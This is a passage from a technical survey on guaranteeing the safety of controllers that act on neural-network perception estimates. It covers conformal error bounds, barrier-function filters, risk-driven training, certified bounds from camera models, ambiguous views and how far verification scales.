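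If training cannot remove the violations at some estimates, the ellipsoid there may be too large for any single command to be safe. The algorithm then collects more samples around those estimates, refits the Gaussian process and trains again, up to six times. Most of the extra samples end up where the controller needs accuracy, mainly near the edge of the safe set.

The safety theorem requires the ellipsoid to contain the true state every time and the barrier condition to hold for every possible estimate. Neither requirement has been proved for the trained system. The ellipsoids have 95% confidence for each state, but Sun and colleagues point out that this does not extend to whole trajectories. The training objective included the barrier condition at 10,000 sampled estimates, with 32 possible states each, and the condition could fail between the samples.

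Tests of the method used a simple vehicle model, a cart that balances a pole, and a car that keeps its lane in the CARLA driving simulator. Each run started from a state where the system would have left the safe set within one second without control. When the controller treated the raw estimates as exact, 58% of the vehicle runs, 85% of the cart runs and 61% of the lane-keeping runs were unsafe. The new method lowered these shares, and it needed fewer samples when it chose them adaptively than when it drew them uniformly.

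The lane-keeping test is the most informative because it uses a real lane-detection network. In the other two tests, the researchers added an artificial error that depended only on quantities the controller could measure exactly. The Gaussian process could therefore learn to predict the error and remove it, so these tests provide little evidence about unpredictable errors.

### Correcting the estimate before the controller uses it

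Miao and colleagues keep the existing controller and change the estimate it receives. Their method finds the *preimage* of the estimate y, which is the set of states x for which M(x) contains y. It then picks the riskiest state in this set, and the controller acts as if that were the true state. For example, if the distance to the car ahead could be anywhere from 18 to 25 m, the controller brakes as it would at 18 m.

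They prove that the corrected system is safe under three conditions:

- The preimage always contains the true state.
- The controller is safe with perfect perception.
- Any command that is safe at a riskier state is also safe at every less risky one.

The condition on risk makes sense for the distance to the car ahead, because braking helps at every distance, but it cannot hold for a lane with two dangerous edges. One edge must count as at least as risky as the other, and a command that steers away from it may steer the car over the other edge. The theorem therefore doesn't fully cover the lane-keeping part of the paper's experiment.

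In that experiment, a simulated car in CARLA had to keep its lane and stay behind another car. The researchers combined three roads, six weather conditions and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. They learned the preimages directly from about 5,000 pairs of states and estimates, using a Bayesian neural network whose weights vary randomly, so it produces a different possible state each time it processes the same estimate.

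The car was safe in all 54 scenarios with perfect perception, but only in the nine with clear skies when it used the real perception networks. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and the car took on average only 2.8% longer to finish than with perfect perception.

Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to imperfect conformance, because in each one the true state was at some point outside the learned set. This explanation is incomplete. The learned sets missed the true state 8.8% of the time on new test data, so the successful runs probably included such misses too. The success rate also depended on the controller. The correction rescued all 15 unsafe scenarios with one steering controller, 12 of 15 with another, and 6 of 15 with the third, although all three used the same perception networks and learned sets.

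## Error bounds that hold with a stated probability

Engineers can rarely prove a limit on a deep network's error at every state, and the theorems that derive a uniform bound from dense training data require far more images than anyone collects. A more practical option is to measure the network's errors and calculate a bound that a new error will stay below with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A statistical method called *conformal prediction* does this without assumptions about how the network works or how its errors are distributed. It does assume that new images come from the same source as those used to measure the errors, and a controller that uses the bound can violate this assumption.

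### Taking a quantile of measured errors

Split conformal prediction, the simplest version, has four steps:

1. Set aside k labelled images that played no part in training the network.
2. Compute the network's error on each one and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α and calculate the rank r = (k + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Use the r-th smallest error as the bound.

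With 99 images and a miss rate of 5%, r is 95, so the bound is the fifth-largest error. The guarantee requires a new image to be *exchangeable* with the 99 others, which means every ordering of the 100 images was equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and it exceeds the bound only if it ranks in the top five.

If r is larger than k, there is no finite bound. A finite bound with miss rate α therefore requires at least 1/α − 1 images. The probability is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers could have drawn. With 99 images, new errors may exceed the bound from one set 3% of the time and the bound from another 8% of the time. Larger sets reduce this variation.

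### A conformal bound in a barrier condition

Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, combine such a bound with an MR-CBF filter. They first calibrate at a single state by taking repeated noisy measurements. This bounds how far the estimate can be from that state, but during operation the controller has only the estimate. They therefore repeat the calibration on a grid of states and use the largest bound. To cover the states between grid points, they add a margin based on the Lipschitz constants of the sensor and the network.

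The filter also has to account for the time between measurements, when the vehicle keeps moving under the last command. Let E be the error bound and F the vehicle's highest speed. The designer picks an allowance Δ larger than E and uses it in place of E in the MR-CBF condition. The next measurement must then arrive within (Δ − E)/F seconds, which is how long the vehicle would take to travel the extra distance Δ − E at its highest speed.

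Yang and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays safe until the next measurement with probability at least 1 − α. Over m such intervals, the guaranteed probability is (1 − α)^m.

The researchers tested the filter on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car driving through a corridor 1.5 units wide. A network estimated the car's position from 64 laser distance readings with random noise. With α = 25%, the calibration gave E = 0.34, and the researchers chose Δ = 0.35. In 30-second runs, the car stayed safe 93% of the time, compared with 16% for a standard filter.

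The theorem guarantees far less than this. The car can move at up to 1.4 units per second, so an allowance of 0.35 requires a new measurement about every 7 milliseconds, or more than 4,000 in a run. The guaranteed probability falls to 42% after three intervals and is practically zero by the end of the run. The test shows that the wider margin helped, but the guarantee doesn't explain the 93%.

### One hour at 30 frames a second

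A miss rate that seems low for one image can be far too high for a long drive. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 an hour. If the error exceeds its bound in one frame out of 1,000, the expected number of misses is 108 per hour.

Suppose the engineers want a 99% chance of no miss in the whole hour. The simplest way to guarantee this is to make the risks of all frames add up to at most 1%. Each frame's miss rate can then be at most 0.01/108,000, or about 9 × 10⁻⁸. Guaranteeing that rate takes at least 10.8 million calibration images, or 100 hours of video, and with that minimum the bound is the largest error among them. The grid method of Yang and colleagues would need that many measurements at every grid point, so a grid of 1,000 states would need more than ten billion.

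Adding up the risks is valid however the errors depend on each other, but it is pessimistic when misses cluster. If the 108 misses come in independent one-second bursts, there are 3.6 bursts per hour on average, and about 3% of hours have none. If they come in 36-second failures, there is one every ten hours on average, and about 90% of hours have none. Clustering doesn't necessarily make the vehicle safer, because a lasting error can push it much farther than a brief one.

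Neighbouring frames in the calibration data are also correlated because they show nearly the same scene, so 10.8 million frames from a few long drives amount to fewer than 10.8 million independent tests. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* describes treating each run as a single case and using its largest error as its score. With this method, 99 one-hour runs are enough for a 99% chance of no miss in an hour.

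The run-by-run method takes about as much driving as the frame-by-frame method, and its bound is again the largest recorded error. But it only requires the runs to be exchangeable, so the errors within a run can depend on each other in any way. Its bound also improves faster with more data. With 1,000 hours of driving, the frame-by-frame method uses the tenth-largest frame error, and the run-by-run method uses the tenth-largest run score. The ten largest frame errors may all come from one bad minute, while the ten largest run scores come from ten different runs.

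A single miss is also often harmless. In the earlier unstable system dx/dt = x + u, with a safe set from −1 to 1 and a feedback constant of 4, a lasting error of size one moves the state by 1.33, but the same error in a single frame moves it by only 0.13. If all other errors stay within 0.5, the state stays in the safe set even when one frame is wrong by as much as 3.1. The simulated camera landings described earlier were also safe despite occasional estimates outside the contract. A guarantee against any miss is therefore stronger than safety requires. To relax it, engineers need to prove limits on how large the misses can be and how many can occur close together.

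### How a controller changes the data behind its own bound

A controller affects which states a vehicle visits, and so which images the network receives. If engineers use a measured error bound to change the controller, the new images may no longer be exchangeable with the calibration images.

Suppose a car moves 0.5 m away from its lane centre to pass parked vehicles, and the network's error is 0.1 m plus 0.2 m for each metre of offset. The engineers measure an error of 0.2 m and make the car keep 0.2 m more distance. The car now passes at an offset of 0.7 m, where the error is 0.24 m, so the bound that was correct for the old controller is too low for the new one. Repeated recalibration raises the margin to 0.24 m, then 0.248 m, and so on towards 0.25 m, where the error equals the margin. If the error grew by a metre or more per metre of offset, the margins would grow without limit.

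*Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) tightens a barrier condition by a conformal bound on the error of a learned model of the system's motion. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a bound can cause a much worse failure by making a safe system unsafe. In its example, the state x must stay at or above zero and changes at the rate −(1 + x)u, but the engineers' model is dx/dt = u, which has the wrong sign.

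During calibration, a constant input of −0.3 moves the state away from the edge, so every run is safe. A bound of 1.34 covers the model error in 90% of these two-second runs. A filter with this margin applies the input 1.34 − 0.5x, which drives the real system towards the edge. From the start of each run, the model error is about twice the bound, and every run leaves the safe set. This example bounds the error of a motion model, but the same circularity arises when the bound is on perception error.

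Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues solve the problem by changing the controller in stages. At each stage, they collect new runs with the current controller, whose margin is r_old, and compute the conformal bound q. The next margin r must satisfy

r ≥ q + κ·|r − r_old|

where κ limits how much the error can change per unit change in the margin. For the car, κ is 0.2. Starting with no margin and q = 0.2 m, the smallest solution is 0.25 m, which is the correct margin at the first attempt.

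The method guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that at least a chosen share of runs at the next stage will be safe. The engineers need a value for κ, and the value given by the general formula grows exponentially with the length of the run. The proof that the margins settle near a fixed value requires κ to be below 1/3. The guarantee is therefore easiest to obtain for short runs and for controllers that change little when the margin changes.

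Other people can also react to a change in the controller. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), for example, a pedestrian behaves differently when a vehicle drives differently. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) looks for a margin that remains valid for the behaviour it causes, like the 0.25 m in the car example. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a controller known to be safe and gives more weight to calibration data that resemble what the new controller will encounter. These weights are hard to calculate for high-dimensional data such as images.

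The grid method of Yang and colleagues avoids the problem in principle. Its bound applies separately at every state, so it holds whichever states the controller visits, provided the noise depends only on the current state.

### Separate bounds for separate regions

Waite and colleagues avoid the circularity by choosing the controller before they calibrate. They use the error bounds only to verify the controller, so the bounds don't affect its commands. Calibration runs and later runs are then exchangeable if their starting states and conditions come from the same distribution.

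The method divides the state space into M regions. The score for each run and region is the largest error while the system was in that region. Each region gets its own conformal bound with a miss rate of α/M, so the risks add up to α for the whole run. With seven regions and α = 5%, the miss rate for each region is 0.7%. Splitting α across 90 time steps instead would leave only 0.06% for each step.

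The researchers tested this on the simulated car that must climb a hill. A network that had not been trained on blurred images estimated the car's position from them. The controller received the exact speed. The researchers used 500 runs to choose the region boundaries with an optimisation algorithm, and another 1,500 to calculate the error bounds. They then used a reachability tool to calculate every state the car could reach in 90 steps if the network's errors stayed within those bounds.

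| Type of bound | Size of the largest reachable set | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One bound for all states | 0.94 | 1,066 s |
| Bounds that vary with time | 0.23 | 1,044 s |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.12 | 5,249 s |

Compared with time-varying bounds, the seven regions halved the uncertainty about the car's motion but took five times as much computation. The guarantee covers 95% of runs, but only for 90 steps. The blur caused no problem because the calibration images were blurred too. Blur that appeared only after calibration would have invalidated the bounds.

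The longer follow-up, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification*, allows regions in several dimensions and a different miss rate in each. It also merges overlapping sets of reachable states to save time. In a second test, on a small racing car with laser sensors, its reachable sets were again smaller than those from time-varying bounds.

### Wider margins for unfamiliar images

*ATOM-CBF* adapts the safety filter to unfamiliar images using an uncertainty score that should be high when an image is unlike the training data. One way to compute the score is to train several copies of the network from different random starting points and measure how much their outputs differ. Another method, SCOD, needs less computation because it uses a single network, comparing how it responds to the new image with how it responded to its training data.

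The researchers find the largest ratio of error to score on familiar images. During operation, they multiply this ratio by the current score and use the result as the error bound in an MR-CBF filter. The filter becomes more cautious as the score rises, without needing the true state.

They trained a network to locate small round obstacles from laser scans and then tested it with much larger squares, triangles and stars. Each filter completed 1,000 simulated runs with a small car:

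| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided | Distance errors within the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBF | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% | – |
| *ATOM-CBF* with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% | 20.6% |
| *ATOM-CBF* with several networks | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% | 70.3% |

The last column shows that the MR-CBF theorem cannot explain the lack of collisions. With SCOD, the distance error exceeded its supposed bound almost 80% of the time, and the heading error did so 46% of the time. The extra caution was evidently enough to prevent collisions in these runs.

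The results also depend on which calibration images the researchers leave out. They discard images whose score is far from the average, mainly to remove cases where the network had a very low uncertainty score but a noticeable error. A safety margin should cover these confident mistakes, but keeping them more than doubles the ratio for distance and cuts the share of runs that reach the goal with SCOD from 96.1% to 28.3%.

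In another test, a simulated four-legged robot approached a cube in a washed-out scene that imitated fog. It crashed in 97 of 100 runs with a standard filter and in none with either version of *ATOM-CBF*. The robot had no goal to reach, so a filter that stopped it would have scored as well. The paper describes its assurances as empirical and gives no probability of safety.

### Barrier functions for a probability distribution

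A filter can also apply the barrier condition to a probability distribution over states, called a *belief*. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (Walia, Black and colleagues, 2025) represents the belief by a mean and a covariance, which describes the spread around the mean. It defines a belief as safe if the average over the worst share δ of possible states is safe. With δ = 5% and a bell-shaped distribution, the mean must be at least 2.06 standard deviations inside the edge of the safe region.

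Earlier belief-based filters assumed that the measurement noise is the same everywhere. Walia and colleagues add a noise term that grows in proportion to the measured quantity. Suppose a robot measures its distance from a marker with a typical error of 5%. From a single reading, it would have to stay 1.03 m inside the edge when the marker is 10 m away, but only 0.21 m when it is 2 m away. Walia and colleagues also adapt the Kalman filter that updates the belief to give less weight to noisier readings.

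The method was safer and less cautious than one that assumed constant noise in two simulations, a system moving along a line and a wheeled vehicle following a path. Learned vision motivates the work, but a noise formula replaces the camera and network. The formula assumes bell-shaped noise with known parameters, and real networks can make sudden large errors that it does not describe. Each new measurement can also shift the belief out of its safe set. The theory limits the probability of this only for a single update, so the risk adds up over a long drive, as in the one-hour calculation.

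### Counting harm instead of size

A bound on the size of errors treats all errors of the same size alike. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) instead calculates the *risk* of each error, meaning how bad the later outcomes are when the controller acts on that error in a given state. The calculation requires a rough model of later errors. Because that model may be wrong, the designer can average over only the worst outcomes.

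One example is a pendulum that leans 0.2 radians from upright. If the network's estimate is 0.4 radians, the controller still pushes in the right direction, but if the estimate is zero, the controller doesn't push at all. Both errors are 0.2 radians, but the second is much riskier.

The researchers add risk to the training loss, so the network learns to avoid harmful errors, and they collect more images in states where an error would raise the risk most. States where failure is unavoidable get no extra images, because accuracy cannot help there. With 50 training examples, the pendulum stayed up for an average of 152 steps when the examples were spread evenly, and for all 500 steps in every trial when the researchers chose them by risk.

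The main test is a camera system that warns a simulated aircraft of other aircraft. The dangerous error is missing an aircraft completely. This error can't be measured in metres, but it can be given a risk, which is highest when there is just enough time left to avoid a collision. The test used 1,000 simulated encounters, all of which would bring the two aircraft within 50 m vertically and 100 m horizontally if neither reacted. Choosing training images by risk reduced these near collisions by 33% compared with ordinary training. Also adding risk to the training objective increased the reduction to 37%.

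This is a large improvement from training alone, but Corso and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safety. It reduces the average number of near collisions but sets no limit that the network must meet. The risk calculation also assumes that errors depend only on the current state, which excludes perception systems that combine several images over time.

Later work uses risk to set requirements and to correct estimates. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2023) uses a simulator of the complete aircraft system to find which levels of perception performance keep it safe. Its search method chooses which simulations to run, and it found the safe levels more accurately and efficiently than two standard methods. Like a tolerance, the result is a requirement on the perception system, but it comes from simulated encounters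 instead of a proof. The correction method of Miao and colleagues, described earlier, uses risk while the vehicle is driving. It can rank states simply by their distance from the lane centre, so it doesn't require a model of future errors.

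## Why a network often cannot be certified to meet its bound

The safety argument requires an error limit that holds for the actual network at every state the system reaches. A *certified bound* is a limit of this kind that has been proved rather than estimated from test images. Researchers have proved such bounds only for small networks and simplified images. Faster computers would remove some of the obstacles, but others would remain even if the network made the best possible use of every image.

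### Output change and true error

Tools for verifying neural networks usually start from one image and a limit on how much each pixel may change. They calculate a range of values for every neuron, layer by layer, ending with a range that must contain the output. Wang and colleagues applied this method to a small network that reads a handwritten digit and outputs a number near 0 if the digit is even and near 1 if it is odd. Over 100 images, the calculated limit on how far the output could move averaged about 0.1 in each direction, and the largest was 0.29.

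These figures limit how far the output moves from its original value, which may itself be wrong. If the network outputs 0.9 for an even digit, its error is 0.9, even if no permitted pixel change moves the output by more than 0.1. For a state estimate, the two quantities are related by

error on the changed image ≤ error on the original image + movement of the output

The tool bounds only the last term. Wang and colleagues assume that the error on the original image, or *base error*, is zero, and say that bounding it is very challenging in general. In GUARDIAN, Rober and colleagues also take the base error as given.

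Engineers may also want to convert a tolerance into a permitted pixel change. They subtract the base error from the tolerance, then search for the pixel limit by bisection, calculating the output range for a guessed limit and raising or lowering the limit depending on the result. Suppose the tolerance is 0.5 m and the base error is 0.2 m, which leaves 0.3 m for pixel changes. If the output can move by 100 m per unit of brightness, where black is 0 and white is 1, each pixel may change by only 0.003, which is less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

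This limit applies to one image, and the limit may be smaller for another. A limit that holds for all images requires what Wang and colleagues call global robustness. Checking it is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They report that existing methods handle only small, simple networks.

A pixel limit suits sensor noise and deliberate attacks, but it describes weather and changes in lighting poorly. Nightfall changes most pixels by far more than 0.003, yet a good network may still locate the lane correctly. To prove that the network does, engineers need a model of what the lane looks like at night.

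### Learned models of the camera

A function that turns states into images lets a proof compare the network's output with the true state, and leaves far fewer inputs to cover. Katz and colleagues built such a function for the taxiing aircraft described earlier, using a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network learns to generate images that a second network misclassifies as real, while the second learns to tell generated images from real ones.

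Their generator takes the aircraft's offset and heading error, plus two numbers that represent differences between images taken at the same offset and heading, such as whether a centre-line dash is in view. Joining the generator to the perception network forms a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. The researchers divided the states into 16,384 cells, calculated the range of steering angles in each, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next.

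For aircraft that start on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the set of reachable states shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre line and stays there. The analysis could not rule out that an aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards would leave the runway before reaching that region. The proof covers the whole loop, so it needs no separate tolerance for the perception error.

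The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on simulated images from one 200-metre stretch of runway and left other weather and times of day to future work. They also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the limits.

To check the coverage, they searched for the generated image closest to each training image. This revealed that one version of the generator wrongly produced only views between the dashes. But a small difference between images doesn't guarantee a small difference in the network's estimate. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, measured a typical pixel error of about 0.04 for this generator on new frames. Rober and colleagues steered an unprotected aircraft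 off the runway with pixel changes of comparable size, 0.021. Unlike the changes in that attack, the generator's errors aren't chosen to do harm, but the proof doesn't cover them.

One remedy is to verify the network on every generated image, allowing enough pixel noise around each to cover the real images. Katz and colleagues list this combination of scene variation and pixel noise as future work.

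Akinwande and colleagues improve the image model instead. Their generator replaces the unexplained extra inputs with physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range, so a proof covers a known set of conditions. On colour images of a simulated road, it scored 0.82 for structural similarity, where identical images score 1, while an earlier GAN scored 0.49. They trained and tested the generator on simulated images and state that no formal guarantee relates it to a real camera.

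### Geometric models of the camera

The optics of a camera are well understood, so for simple scenes engineers can write down the image model instead of learning it. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) does this for an aircraft approaching a runway. It models the runway's edges as two straight lines and sets a pixel to 1 if a line crosses it and 0 otherwise. Perspective requires dividing by distance, which a network of standard ReLU neurons cannot do exactly, so the paper describes the aircraft's state by where the ends of the lines appear in the image. The remaining steps fit into a network with fixed weights and 68 neurons per pixel for each line.

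They joined this network to a controller that turns images of 16 by 16 pixels directly into pitch commands. The verification then has two stages:

1. Divide the states into regions and find how much the command may vary within a region before a simplified model of the aircraft violates the safety requirement. This is a tolerance for the command instead of the state estimate.
2. Use a verification tool to check that the joined network stays within this tolerance in each region.

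The second stage took an average of 76 seconds per region, so the 4,096 regions of their grid would take about 86 hours. The controller passed, but it only had to avoid one unsafe combination of distance, altitude and pitch over 20 steps. The camera model also has no image noise, which Santa Cruz and Shoukry list as a limitation, and its images contain only the two lines.

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, aim directly at the distance from the true state. Their network estimates a camera's *pose*, meaning its position and orientation, relative to a flat object of known shape. They generate the ideal black-and-white image for every pose on a grid, run the network on each, and record the largest error ε. To cover the poses between grid points, they use the bound

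error ≤ (δ + η)(L_C·L_N + 1) + ε

Here η is the grid spacing and δ is the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image. L_C bounds how fast the image changes with the pose, and L_N bounds how fast the network's output changes with the image.

For a road sign up to 1.5 m from the camera, the formula gave error bounds of 434 mm and 21.8 degrees. For a 30 by 10 cm model of runway markings, seen from 1.2 to 4 m, it gave 2,033 mm and 31.5 degrees. Most of each distance bound is the network's largest error on the grid, which was 375 mm for the sign and 1,963 mm for the markings. At a tolerance of 0.5 m, the sign network would pass and the markings network would fail, provided the constants in the formula are right.

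Older geometric methods were more accurate on typical images of the sign. The best had a median position error of 4 mm, compared with 57 mm for the network. But that method gave no usable answer for 16% of the images, and its orientation error reached 66 degrees. The network always gave an answer, and its orientation error was at most 11.5 degrees in the same test.

The bound requires the whole object to be in view and only a limited number of pixels to be wrong. Santa Cruz and colleagues point out that a large obstruction or an overall change in lighting can make more pixels wrong than the bound allows.

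### States that look the same

Some errors come from the scene, and no network can avoid them. Suppose two states x₁ and x₂ are a distance d apart and produce the same image. An estimator that uses only this image must give the same estimate x̂ for both. By the triangle inequality,

d ≤ |x₁ − x̂| + |x̂ − x₂|

The two errors add up to at least d, so at least one is d/2 or more. This holds for every estimator, however much data its designers have.

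If a road looks identical to a camera at two points 12 m apart, the estimated position along the road is wrong by at least 6 m at one of them. If the same view recurs every 12 m at ten points, the first and last are 108 m apart, and the error is at least 54 m at one of them. A controller that tolerates 5 m of error cannot rely on this camera alone, whatever network processes the images.

Images that are merely similar cause a weaker form of the problem. If they differ by an amount s and the network's output has Lipschitz constant L with respect to the image, the two estimates are at most L·s apart. One of the errors is then at least

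(d − L·s)/2

A network that barely reacts to pixel changes cannot distinguish states that are far apart but look nearly alike, so training for robustness can conflict with accuracy when such states occur.

Dean and colleagues assume that each image determines the state, which rules out the problem. Dean and Recht consider this assumption reasonable where the surroundings have enough distinctive features. It can never strictly hold for a digital camera, because there are infinitely many poses and only finitely many images. Santa Cruz and colleagues therefore require only that poses with the same image lie within a distance δ of each other.

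The road sign example shows how a larger ambiguity arises. The sign is a triangle with cut-off corners, so it looks the same after a rotation of 120 degrees. Excluding the rotated views from the region where the bound applies keeps δ small, which is acceptable if the vehicle can never see the sign from those angles.

When the ambiguous states can all occur, engineers have three options:

- **Another sensor.** On the road with repeating views, a satellite receiver accurate to within 5 m leaves a range of only 10 m, which contains at most one of the matching points.
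- **Memory.** A car that knows where it started can count the distance it has driven. If this count is wrong by at most 2%, the range of possible positions stays narrower than 12 m for the first 300 m. Memory doesn't help if the starting point is also ambiguous and all later images match too.
- **A different controller.** A car that only has to keep its lane doesn't need its position along the road. The taxiing network of Katz and colleagues likewise estimates only the offset and heading, so it doesn't matter that different parts of the runway look alike.

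Santa Cruz and colleagues suggest that a filter could add memory in a way that is compatible with their bound, by intersecting the set of poses certified from each image with the set that the vehicle's motion allows. They leave analyzing this filter to future work.

### Missed and phantom objects

As the first section noted, a missed object is hard to express as an error in metres. So is a phantom object, which the network detects where there is nothing.

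Engineers can measure such errors in metres by converting the network's list of objects into the free distance ahead. Suppose a pedestrian stands 15 m away and a parked truck 60 m away. If the network misses the pedestrian, it overestimates the free distance by 45 m. If it detects a phantom object at 5 m, it underestimates the distance by 10 m. But a controller that tolerates overestimates of 45 m would have to stop 45 m before every obstacle, so a safety margin cannot practically protect against a lasting miss.

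The duration of a miss is a more useful measure. A car travelling at 15 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 19 m to stop. If a standing pedestrian comes into view at 40 m, the car can travel another 21 m, or 1.4 seconds, before it has to brake. At 30 frames a second, the network can miss the pedestrian in 42 consecutive frames without causing a collision. Multiplying the miss rates of single frames would greatly understate the risk of a longer run of misses, because whatever hides the pedestrian in one frame is likely to do so in the next.

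Lowering the network's detection threshold reduces misses but produces more phantom detections. These are harmless to the robot in front of the wall, which stops early, but a car that brakes hard for a phantom can be hit from behind. Two approaches from earlier sections handle both kinds of error without measuring error size. The discrete contracts of Păsăreanu and colleagues list the acceptable outputs for each state, and Corso and colleagues rate an error by its consequences.

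Proving that a network never misses an object requires a model of every image in which the object appears. Santa Cruz and colleagues attempt such a proof for their flat objects. Their detector estimates the pose, generates the ideal images for a grid of poses within the certified error, and reports the object as present if one of these images matches the camera image. They prove that, on ideal images, the detector never misses an object or reports one that is absent.

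If some pixels may be wrong, the detector has to accept approximate matches. The theorem still rules out misses, but a different object that looks similar enough can be mistaken for the target. For scenes with other objects in view, the method groups the poses and, for each group, masks out every pixel the target could not occupy. If another object partly overlaps the unmasked area, the method guarantees only that its list of candidate poses includes one within the error bound, and the other candidates may be false detections.

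This method was run on 1,320 camera frames of the model runway markings. It works because the exact outline of the markings is known, so it does not extend to pedestrians, who have no fixed outline.

### An error at a single point

The section on linear controllers described Dean and Recht's example of an unstable system that fails although its network is wrong at only one point inside an interval. To see it in numbers, take a system whose state doubles at every step unless the controller acts:

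x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t)

The command is the target minus 2x̂, where x̂ is the network's estimate of the state, so with perfect perception the state reaches the target in one step. The network is exact for states between −1 and 1, except at 0.6. It outputs zero at 0.6 and everywhere outside this interval. The target is 0.6 for one step and zero after that.

| Step | True state | Estimate | Target | Command |
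|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a correct estimate at step 1, the command would have been −1.2 and the state would have returned to zero, but instead the state keeps doubling.

The example relies on two faults, because the controller would recover at the next step if the network were accurate at 1.2. A random disturbance would almost never put the state at exactly 0.6, but the result is much the same if the network fails between 0.600 and 0.601. Its average error over the whole interval is then 0.0003, and a test set of 1,000 images from random states in that interval has a 61% chance of missing the faulty band. If small disturbances spread the state evenly within 0.01 of the target, about one visit in 20 ends in failure.

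A limit on how fast the error can change, like the slope bound in the section on training data, would rule out such narrow faults. If the error changes by at most 10 per unit of state and is 0.6 at one state, it is at least 0.55 at every state within 0.005 of that one. Testing at intervals of 0.01 would then reveal the fault, but engineers first have to prove the slope limit.

### Constants that come from samples

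Many of the guarantees in earlier sections depend on slopes or base errors estimated from samples, and these estimates can be too low. For a network alone, engineers can instead calculate a valid Lipschitz constant from the weights, although it may be far larger than necessary.

Constants that describe the scene are harder to obtain. Engineers can compute almost every quantity in Dean and Recht's error bound for kernel regression from the training data. The exception is the constant that limits how much the true state can change when the image changes slightly, which Dean and Recht call difficult to measure. This constant becomes very large when distant states look nearly the same, and a sample may not include the two most similar views.

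The bound of Santa Cruz and colleagues has problems with three of its constants, even though their camera model is known exactly:

- **δ, the ambiguity of the images.** They set it to zero because no two of the 1.58 million sampled views of the sign were identical. As they explain themselves, poses between the samples must sometimes share an image, so the true value is above zero.
- **L_C, the constant of the camera model.** They set it to 1. But a black-and-white image changes in jumps, since an arbitrarily small movement of the camera can flip a pixel. A function with such jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant.
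- **L_N, the constant of the network.** They report 0.1651 for the sign and use it in millimetres. Two images of 640 by 480 pixels with values of 0 and 1 differ by at most √307,200, or about 554. The position estimates for any two images would then be at most 92 mm apart. For cameras 500 mm and 1,500 mm from the sign, this would force an error of at least 454 mm at one of them, which is more than the certified 434 mm.

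The reported L_N therefore can't be correct in these units, and may refer to rescaled outputs. The errors measured in the tests did stay below the published bounds, but the formula doesn't prove those bounds with these constants. A sound version could calculate how many pixels can flip between neighbouring grid poses and combine that count with a constant for the network in the right units. The count should be computable from the geometry of a known flat object, but the resulting bound may be much larger.

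### How large a network can be verified

The survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why perception networks are hard to verify: they can have billions of parameters, they lack formal specifications, and they are sensitive to slight changes in the surroundings. The networks and images in completed proofs are much smaller.

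The taxiing images were originally colour pictures of 200 by 360 pixels, or 216,000 numbers each. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), by Cai, Fan and Bak, the original study made verification tractable by reducing each image to 128 grey values and replacing its image generator with a smaller network. Cai and colleagues introduced a harder test, in which a simulated car must brake before it reaches a stationary obstacle. A network estimates the distance from images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the controller updates its command 20 times a second.

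The test divides the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. A cell counts as verified if the car stays safe starting from any state in it, under every image the generator can produce, and as falsified if a simulated run from it is unsafe.

| Images and method | Verified | Falsified | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
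| Grey, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The grey version is now completely solved. Much of the progress came from combining forward calculations from the starting states with backward calculations from a collision. Together they resolved 3,774 cells that forward analysis had left open. The falsified cells make up about a third of the total. In some of them, the car may start too close or too fast to stop.

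The result for grey images is complete, but its GAN reproduces the road poorly (structural similarity 0.45), so the result establishes little about a car with a real camera. The colour result uses Akinwande and colleagues' more faithful generator. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the colour result's 1,825 undecided cells, and they estimate that finishing would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

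Even these colour images contain only 3,072 numbers, compared with 1.8 million for the camera image in the first section. The number of state variables also limits certification. The braking test has only two, which gives 10,000 cells, but six variables at the same resolution would give a trillion. Santa Cruz and colleagues can use images of 640 by 480 pixels because they run the network on individual images instead of calculating ranges for every neuron. But a pose has six dimensions, so halving their grid spacing would require 64 times as many images.

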